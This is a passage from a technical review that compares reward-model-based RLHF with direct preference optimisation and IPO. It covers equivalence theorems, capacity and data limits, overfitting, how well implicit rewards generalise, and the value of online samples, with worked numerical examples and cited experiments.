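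Let π̂ be the policy that direct fitting produces. Fitting a reward model minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is log π̂. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of log π̂(y) over samples y from the policy π, plus the entropy of π. That sum equals −KL(π ‖ π̂), which is highest when π = π̂, so training a reward model first leads to the same policy as direct fitting.

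The second theorem restores the reference policy, with β = 1. The implicit reward is now log(π/π_ref), and the language model may not be able to express the same functions in this form. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the language model can represent the policies that best fit the pairs, both with and without the reference term in the loss. Under this realisability condition, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and maximising its score minus the KL divergence.

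Neither theorem requires a minimum number of preference pairs. With too few pairs, training a separate reward model and using direct preference optimisation lead to the same mistakes, unless some answers were never compared. In that case, several policies may fit the data equally well, and the two methods may produce different ones.

The two routes also don't need the Bradley-Terry assumption to agree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that the two optimal policies are identical for any pattern of preferences, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum point. For the three labellers with cyclic majorities, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so both routes return the reference policy, and neither handles the cycle better than the other.

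Given these results, it is puzzling that training a separate reward model first often works better in practice than direct preference optimisation. Swamy and colleagues note that a reward model can only lose information about the labellers' choices, and that generating new answers from the policy adds no new information about them. Their experiments suggest that the two-stage method does better because a good reward model can be easier to learn than a good policy.

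Exact optimisation is also hard to achieve. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward to measure how well each method optimised the shared objective. Over 22 training runs, which included other baselines, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. PPO optimised the objective less well even when it trained on the true reward rather than a learned one. The result comes from one simple task and a GPT-2 model, but it shows that two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies.

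### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, kept the assumptions of exact optimisation and unlimited data but dropped the assumption that the models can represent what they need to. They judged each policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence, which is what both methods are supposed to maximise.

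| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| **Policy too limited** | The reward-model route is at least as good and sometimes better | Either route can be better |

Their small example explains the two cells with a clear winner. Answers D and E both have a true reward of 1, answer F has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the probability. With β = 0.1, the best possible policy splits nearly all its probability between D and E, for a net reward of 0.96.

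The policy may be limited because the language model represents F as exactly halfway between D and E, so that log π(F) is always the average of log π(D) and log π(E). The policy can then no longer make both good answers more likely than the bad one, because raising D above F pushes E below F by the same factor. With the correct reward, reinforcement learning finds the best compromise, which is to give one of the good answers almost every time, for a net reward of 0.89. DPO instead tries to match all the comparisons, including the even split between D and E. Raising D above F improves the fit on that pair but worsens the fit on the other pairs by more, so DPO's loss is lowest when all three answers are equally likely. The policy therefore stays at the reference, with a net reward of 0.67.

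Shi and colleagues proved that the gap in this example remains when DPO compares fresh answers (online DPO), even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's loss close to the true objective.

If the halfway restriction applies to the reward model but not the policy, the result reverses. The reward model has to score F halfway between D and E, and its best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimise, so it returns the reference policy, at 0.67. DPO fits the comparisons with an unrestricted policy and reaches 0.96.

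When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the two routes give equal results, although online DPO can sometimes beat both. If the policy is more expressive than the reward model, either route can do better. In one construction, Shi and colleagues give the policy the halfway restriction and allow only one reward function, which ranks D first, F second and E last. This ranking is wrong, since E is as good as D. Yet training against it moves probability towards D and gives a net reward of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. The reward model does better here by luck, so a rule that always favoured one route in this case would fail.

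For real language models, Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model. A reward model can score an essay once it is finished, but the policy has to give each word a probability that reflects how good the finished essays would be if the reference policy continued from there. The best policy's probabilities therefore combine the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, which makes them harder to represent than the reward alone. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues could train their largest policy with a much smaller reward model.

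Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a public dataset about safe answers. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and linear head. The reward-model route did better with the limited policy, and online DPO did better with the limited reward model. Online DPO also did better with both limits, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The experiments used three random seeds and restrictions chosen to match the theory. They show that the effects can occur in a language model, but not how large the effects are in a modern one.

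They also cite larger studies by other groups, but one of these supports their case less well than they suggest. They attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in the film-review experiment to a weak reward model, which can't be the whole explanation because DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### Learning from a limited number of pairs

Even when both models can represent what they need, one may need more data to learn it. Shi and colleagues showed this with a task in which each answer has two tokens and the reward is a weighted sum of the tokens' features. The first token has d features, only k of which affect the reward. When a problem is *sparse* in this way, a method designed for mostly zero weights can learn from much less data.

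The reward model can use this sparsity because it only needs to find the k weights that matter. DPO has to learn the probability of the first token, which depends on that token's own contribution to the reward and on how good the second token is likely to be after it. How good the second token is likely to be can depend on all d features, so the weights DPO has to estimate are no longer sparse. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the reward gaps is of order d/n for DPO and (k log d)/n for the reward model.

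If 41 of 4,096 features matter, k log d is about 341, so the reward model's error would be roughly 12 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. But the gain depends heavily on sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the error would be 2.9 times smaller at 4.2% and 1.6 times smaller at 7.5%.

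The construction is also very stylised:

- Answers have only two tokens, and the proofs do not directly extend to three or more.
- The features are fixed and the models are linear in them, whereas developers usually train the whole network.
- The weights for the second token are given in advance.
- The reward model's fast rate needs an estimator that searches for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. Ordinary reward-model training does nothing of the kind.

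Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises the size of the weights. Its guaranteed error is of order √((k log d)/n), which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², and with that much data the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the advantage over DPO is proven only for the impractical one.

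Separate reward models and DPO need the same amount of data in a simpler setting, where the policy chooses a whole answer in one step from fixed features. The difference in data requirements comes from generating answers token by token. The general claim that DPO has a harder target to learn is more convincing than the particular rates. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, reward models learned the labels better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

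### When the labels always agree

The two routes agree even without the Bradley-Terry assumption, but only if the loss reaches its minimum at finite reward values. Azar and colleagues point out that it doesn't if one answer always wins, because the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is then infinite. The formula for π* divides this gap by β, but the gap stays infinite, so the losing answer gets a probability of zero however strong the KL penalty is.

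All the labels for a pair can agree even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of labellers prefer one answer and three of them compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that answer. Pairs usually get only one label, so the data can't show any disagreement.

The reward model's loss has the same flaw, but the consequences differ. Suppose annotators always prefer one answer to another, and the reference policy gives both equal probability. A predicted preference of 99.3% requires an implicit-reward gap of 5. With β = 5, the chosen answer then only has to be e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. The loss is still above zero, though, so training keeps increasing that ratio. A larger β slows the increase but doesn't stop it.

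Suppose a separate reward model stops training when the gap between its rewards for the two answers reaches 5. Reinforcement learning with β = 5 makes the chosen answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and further training towards the same optimum doesn't increase that ratio. With β = 1 the ratio would be 148. The KL penalty works because the reward model has not fitted its data perfectly, which keeps the gap finite. Azar and colleagues therefore argue that underfitting the reward model is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference policy, and that DPO loses this protection.

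One experiment tested DPO on three answers, a, b and c, with one comparison for each pair. Answer a beat both of the others, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, the policy gave a nearly all the time at every value of β tested. An answer that never wins a comparison has the opposite problem, since DPO pushes its probability towards zero. This is probably more common in real data, where most answers appear only once, and one loss is weak evidence that a policy should never give an answer.

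These experiments show where the loss leads if training continues for long enough, not where a typical run ends. Each answer had its own parameter, and the policy trained thousands of times on three comparisons, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all answers and usually sees each pair only a few times. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also stop DPO early. The protection from a reward model also comes from incomplete training, so DPO's disadvantage depends partly on which training stage is stopped early. With a separate reward model, developers can stop fitting it early and still choose β afterwards. In DPO, the number of training steps and β jointly determine how far the policy moves.

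### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes what the policy maximises. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds of beating a comparison answer. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they rise about as much when the chance of winning goes from 95% to 98% as when it goes from 50% to 73%. IPO instead maximises the chance of winning minus β times the KL divergence. Because that chance cannot exceed 1, the penalty always has an effect.

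Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

h = log(π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)) − log(π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x))

The IPO loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. This target is 0.5 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 0.1. If two answers start out equally likely and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability moves towards 100% for all three values of β.

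Like DPO, IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. A separate reward model is therefore only one way to avoid the overfitting that Azar and colleagues describe, along with changing the loss or limiting training. They support IPO with proofs and with problems that have three or four possible answers, and they left tests on language models to later work.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target can also be too small to change which answer is more likely. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer ten times as likely as the chosen one, and β is 0.5. The target for h is then 1, and a policy that meets it exactly still makes the rejected answer 3.7 times as likely as the chosen one. A KL penalty is meant to have some of this effect, as with answer A in the example with β = 5. But IPO uses the same target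 for every pair, however large the reference policy's mistake.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection, which also applies to DPO. Both losses depend on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and neither directly limits how far each probability moves from the reference. For example, if the reference probabilities of A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and labellers have compared only B and C, the policy can cut B to 0.03 and C to 0.02 without changing their ratio or either loss. A's probability then rises to 0.95, and the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.49 nats. PPO's objective would penalise that increase, because it measures the divergence on answers from the policy itself.

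## How well explicit and implicit rewards rank unseen answers

A policy trained with DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, so a developer could use the policy as a scorer instead of training a separate reward model. This works only if the implicit reward correctly ranks answers outside the training pairs. The equivalence proofs don't guarantee this, because two scorers can fit the same pairs equally well and still disagree about new answers.

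Comparisons of released models also don't establish which type of reward ranks unseen answers better. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, tested the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. This implicit reward picked the better answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of the same size. But the two models had different base models and training data, and either difference could explain the gap. A fair test trains both types from the same language model on the same preference pairs.

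### Ranking accuracy and three ways to test it

Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a scorer gives the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one, with half credit for ties. Random guessing gives 50%. The best possible accuracy is usually below 100% because labellers disagree. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that it equals the average share of labellers who side with the majority. If three quarters of labellers prefer the same answer in every pair, even a perfect scorer will match a single label only 75% of the time.

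For an implicit reward, high accuracy means that training shifted the odds towards the better answer. The policy may still give the rejected answer a higher probability, as in the example of IPO's fixed target, and both answers may have become less likely. Wills and colleagues therefore warn against using this accuracy to judge the quality of the answers a policy generates. It does measure how well the policy works as a scorer, which is what matters here.

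Test pairs can differ from the training pairs in several ways, and the results depend heavily on which:

- *Familiar data* are new pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.
- A *token-level shift* keeps the meaning of the answers but changes their wording, or even their language.
- A *domain shift* changes the kind of task, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

### The early finding

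Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They trained each of three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, separately on three datasets of comparisons: UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 ranked answers to a wide range of prompts; Chatbot Arena conversations; and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

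On familiar data, the explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

The reward that ranks answers better on familiar data may rank them worse on new data. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs from that dataset (75.3% against 71.7%), but less accurate on the other five datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

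The five other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward in both cases. It also led to weaker policies when each type of reward labelled fresh answers for two further rounds of DPO. Policies trained with the explicit reward won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, while those trained with the implicit reward won 11.1%.

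Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena was an exception on some tests. Its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets. It also led on RewardBench, by 60.1% to 56.3%, mostly because of the reasoning category. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data on UltraFeedback, and used different settings for the two types of reward, so gaps of a point or two may partly reflect tuning.

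### A closer comparison on chat and mathematics

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the gap. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned models in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both types were trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss and three random seeds. Both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so a failure to learn those pairs does not explain the gap.

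The chat experiments used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. For the token-level shift, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Code problems and two sets of mathematics problems provided the domain shift. The mathematics experiments used 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions. Here the mathematics part of RewardBench served as the token-level shift, and its chat and code pairs served as the domain shift.

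| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Familiar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Familiar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On familiar chat data, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons (six models with three seeds each). The gap was much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback, where the explicit model led by zero to three points. Training set size may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs. In Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, explicit reward models also did better when pairs were scarce.

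Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording. The chat results support this less directly than the mathematics results. Rewording the chat answers lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the implicit rewards were less accurate afterwards mainly because they had been less accurate before. Razin and colleagues explain this by saying that held-out chat pairs already resemble a token-level shift, because they express similar things to the training answers in different words.

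In the mathematics setting, the two types were equally accurate on familiar data, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the implicit rewards fell to chance while the explicit models stayed as accurate as before. Training on mathematics seems to have hurt the implicit rewards on this test, since those trained on chat ranked 73.7% of the same pairs correctly. However, RewardBench and RewardMATH probably differ in more than wording, so this is a less clean test than the paraphrases.

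The explicit models also gave answers more widely separated scores. After correcting for the scale of the scores, the average gap between two familiar chat answers was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this gap, but a wider gap helps reinforcement learning because nearly equal scores provide little signal for improving the policy.

### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

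Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of an unseen answer. They simplify by holding the hidden states fixed and training only the last layer, which is the linear head for an explicit model and the unembedding layer for an implicit one.

For an explicit model, the unseen answer's score changes by

η × (1 − σ(d)) × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

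where η is the learning rate, d is the current gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, and the dot multiplies two hidden states entry by entry and adds up the results. The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The words of the answers matter only through these hidden states, which summarise whole answers. Since pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states, a lesson learned from one phrasing can carry over to another.

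An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so a training step acts on it token by token. The change in an unseen answer's reward compares each of its tokens with each token of the chosen and rejected answers. For a token a in the new answer and a token b in the chosen one, the comparison has the weight

ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − p(a in b's place) − p(b in a's place) + overlap

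The overlap is the probability that two tokens match when one is drawn independently from the model's predictions at each position. It multiplies the alignment of the hidden states at the two positions. The sign is reversed for the rejected answer.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 40% and "no" 10% in both places, and the chosen answer contains "yes". The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the new answer also contains "yes", the weight is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and its reward tends to rise. If it contains "certainly", the weight is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and its reward tends to fall. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from the words that could replace it, which are often synonyms. Training on the chosen answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same thing.

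### When every test word is new

Razin and colleagues proved this for an extreme case in which each answer is a single token. Their theorem addresses, for example, whether each type of reward ranks "certainly" above "nope" after training with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected.

The unembedding layer has a separate set of weights for each token. The implicit reward gap between "yes" and "no" depends only on the weights for those two tokens, because the rest of the probability calculation cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. Training on this pair therefore doesn't change the weights for "certainly" or "nope". Their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the accuracy is exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

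An explicit reward model scores every answer with the same weights. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0.2) for "yes", (−1, 0.1) for "no", (0.9, 0.4) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.3) for "nope". Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" moves the weights in the direction of the difference between their hidden states, (2, 0.1). This raises the score of "certainly" in proportion to 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.84 and lowers that of "nope" in proportion to 1.57. The model therefore learns to rank "certainly" above "nope", although neither word appeared in training.

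The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The hidden states stay fixed.
- Every training answer is one token long.
- Each type of reward is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the implicit reward's reference policy is the model it started from.
- The test answers are also single tokens, none of which appeared as an answer in training.

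Under these conditions, the implicit reward scores 50% on any such test set. With enough training, the explicit model is guaranteed to rank correctly at least the test pairs that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training pair a reward gap of at least 1. If the hidden states don't place "certainly" near "yes", the explicit model may do no better than guessing.

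Real answers are long and share most of their vocabulary with the training data, so an implicit reward is seldom computed on new tokens alone. The theorem isolates this weakness, but we can't use it to predict how large the weakness is in practice.

### The paraphrase experiment

With longer answers, an implicit reward's accuracy can fall far below 50%. Razin and colleagues used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as explicit and implicit rewards, this time updating all the parameters.

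Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including for the test prompts. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit models kept an accuracy of 1.0, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the test prompts. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

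An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit rewards preferred the wrong answer in 98% of pairs. Random guessing would have scored 0.5, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction, which the negative weights make possible. The hidden states already contained the information the explicit models needed. Before any reward training, a max-margin separator fitted to the original answers correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the other models.

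The word "My" may explain part of the reversal, because it begins half of the rejected answers and both of the paraphrases that express agreement. DPO's loss makes "My" a less likely opening, which lowers the implicit reward of answers that should have ranked higher. This is still a token-level cue of the kind Razin and colleagues describe, but other phrases might have given a less extreme figure. The experiment shows how badly an implicit reward can fail, but two paraphrases on each side are too few to estimate how often it will.

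Razin and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to test two other differences between the reward types. An implicit reward uses the hidden states of every token in the answer and subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, while a standard explicit model uses only the last token's hidden state and has no reference term. Neither difference explained the gap, since explicit models that averaged all the hidden states and implicit rewards without a reference behaved much like the standard versions.

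Generative reward models, a third type of scorer, also support the token-level explanation. They read the answer, then a question about whether it is correct, and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Like a policy, they have an ordinary unembedding layer, but their score doesn't depend on how probable the answer's own words are. After training on RewardMATH, they ranked 91.8% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 98.8% for explicit models and 51.5% for implicit rewards.

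### New domains can favour the implicit reward

When the test domain differed from the training domain, the order often reversed and implicit rewards did better than explicit reward models. After training on chat, implicit rewards ranked 73.7% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, while explicit models ranked 51.3% correctly, barely better than guessing. On code the figures were 83.0% and 75.4%, and on RewardMATH both types scored 59%. After training on mathematics, implicit rewards scored 74.0% on code, against 60.4% for explicit models.

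The other domain-shift results in the mathematics setting give little evidence about which type is better. When models trained on RewardMATH ranked chat answers, both types scored between 43% and 49%, no better than guessing, so neither would have been useful. Each test set had only 200 pairs, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 3 points. Differences of one or two points could be noise, but the differences of 14 and 22 points are too large to be explained that way.

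The token-level mechanism explains why explicit models might lose their advantage in a new domain, where the test answers are no longer similar in meaning to the training answers. It doesn't explain why implicit rewards are ahead by 22 points, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of training data may also matter. They trained Gemma-2B models on the much larger version of UltraFeedback and tested them on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code. The implicit reward scored 71.7%, close to Razin and colleagues' results, but the explicit model scored 83.0%. Explicit models may therefore need more than 2,000 chat pairs to rank mathematics and code well. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different base models.

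*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rates DPO's generalisation to unfamiliar data as weak and classical RLHF's as strong, citing Lin and colleagues for the DPO rating. A single grade for each method is too coarse for these results. The evidence favours an explicit reward model for scoring new answers to familiar kinds of prompt. For a new kind of task, a developer would have to compare both scorers on a few hundred labelled pairs from that task.

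### Does an implicit reward have to learn to generate?

Some researchers have also suggested that implicit rewards rank answers poorly because the policy has to learn to generate answers as well as score them. For many tasks, producing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, and an explicit reward model only has to recognise it.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly even if its policy rarely generates correct ones. The implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The probability then rises by a factor of at most e⁵ ≈ 148, so the policy can rank perfectly and still answer correctly only about once in 7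 million attempts.

This limit is loose when β is small. At β = 0.01, which Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, a margin of 1 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is practically no restriction. The proof shows that a model can rank answers correctly without being able to generate them, but testing whether this happens in training required an experiment.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no fast method is known for finding one in large networks. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer gave an order that did not. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, as both an explicit and an implicit reward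 model on 1,000 pairs and tested both versions on 200 more.

The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model ranked 98.0% correctly. When the implicit reward's policy generated a cycle for each training and test prompt, none was correct. Results were similar when the size and density of the networks were changed.

The policy made one attempt at each of 1,200 prompts and never succeeded. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.25%, whereas a random order of ten points has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of matching a given cycle. The policy could therefore have become much better at generating cycles without the test detecting it. Even so, the scorer was right 99% of the time and the generator succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the same skill clearly does not limit both.

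The result concerns how accurately models score answers on an artificial task. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that, as Swamy and colleagues hypothesise, the difficulty of generating good answers may still help to explain why policies trained with DPO often give worse answers than those trained with reinforcement learning.

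## What a reward model adds when it labels new samples

Developers can use a reward model to compare new answers from the policy, then train the policy on those comparisons. Policies trained this way often beat policies trained with offline DPO, even when the reward model learned from the same preference pairs. This is puzzling because the new comparisons contain no new human judgements. Anyone with the original pairs, the pretrained network and the new answers could compute every label the reward model assigns. The equivalence theorems also imply that both methods should produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

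Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out where the advantage comes from. They considered six explanations and favoured the view that a reward is often easier to learn than a policy that earns it. Their results are good evidence that the advantage exists, but they rule out the other explanations less firmly than the paper suggests.

### The summarisation experiment

To isolate the effect of the newly labelled answers, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss in both conditions and changed only the training data. They fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. For offline DPO, they then trained each model on about 93,000 human comparisons.

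For online DPO, a reward model was first trained from the same fine-tuned model on the same comparisons. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The policy then trained with the same settings as before, using the top summary as the chosen answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer. This was a single round of online training, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones.

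| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO did about 6 points better at both model sizes when starting from the same supervised model and training for the same number of steps. A single policy's win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because the figures are averages over three training runs and the gap appears at both sizes. For the smaller model, an online round after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the human comparisons added only 2.5.

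In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also trained on progressively smaller fractions of the comparisons and reported a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. The gap in the later version, which omits this experiment, is 6 points. The earlier version also includes a check that does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments. An online round after offline DPO improved the policy's score on the training objective, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty.

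The two kinds of training data differed in how the pairs were chosen as well as in who wrote the summaries. Each online pair contained the best and worst of 25 attempts, whereas nobody had selected the human-labelled pairs for contrast. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the clearer contrast in the online pairs.

### Answers that nobody compared

Two papers from 2024 had already tried to explain why online training does better than offline training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that sampling from the current policy is essential. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues argued that PPO rules out some undesirable policies that DPO's loss allows. They constructed a case in which DPO favours an answer that PPO with a reward model would never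 give.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that this construction requires labellers who always agree and a learned reward with arbitrarily large errors. They proved a similar result without either condition, using coverage. The pairs cover a policy if they include the kinds of answer the policy is likely to give.

The earlier example with answers A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, shows the problem. If labellers have compared only B and C, DPO's loss doesn't constrain A's probability, so it is the same for the last two policies in this table (with β = 1):

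| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | Average reward | KL divergence | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best policy π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.582 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Policy that favours A | 0.900 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.38 | −0.22 |

The policy in the last row gives the worst answer 90% of the time, yet no policy has a lower DPO loss on these comparisons. More labels for B and C would not change this.

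A reward model trained on the same comparisons has no label for A either, so its score for A depends on how the network generalises. Suppose it scores B and C correctly and gives A 1.5, halfway between them. Reinforcement learning would then leave A's probability almost unchanged at 0.49, for a net reward of 0.77. Because reinforcement learning applies a KL penalty to the policy's own answers, it would raise A's probability to 0.9 only if A's score reached 3.7, well above the reward of the best answer.

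Song and colleagues' proof uses an even harder case, in which the reference policy never gives the third answer. They assume that DPO's implicit reward has only a small error, ε, on each of the other two answers. If the reward is too low by ε on both, the probability of each is e^(−ε/β) times what it should be. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the two probabilities add up to 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% has to go to the third answer. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets 63%. Since the reference policy gives that answer a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

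A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can still be very large. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO's guarantee requires this ratio to be at most C for every possible policy. DPO's shortfall in net reward is then at most of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's answers. The guarantee for the reward-model route only requires the limit to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

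If all scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The reference policy incurs no penalty, and moving away from it can raise the average score by at most 2R, so the best policy's penalty, which is β times its divergence, cannot exceed 2R.

The argument requires the scores to be bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-model route would fail in the same way if an answer that was never compared could get an arbitrarily high score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalise scores during reinforcement learning. Even with bounded scores, the guarantee can be weak. Scores between −5 and 5 with β = 0.1 allow a divergence of up to 100 nats, and a policy with a modest average divergence can still make a particular answer vastly more likely than before. The theorem shows that DPO has a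 worse worst case, but it doesn't measure how much of the 6-point gap comes from poor coverage.

### How training affects answers outside the pairs

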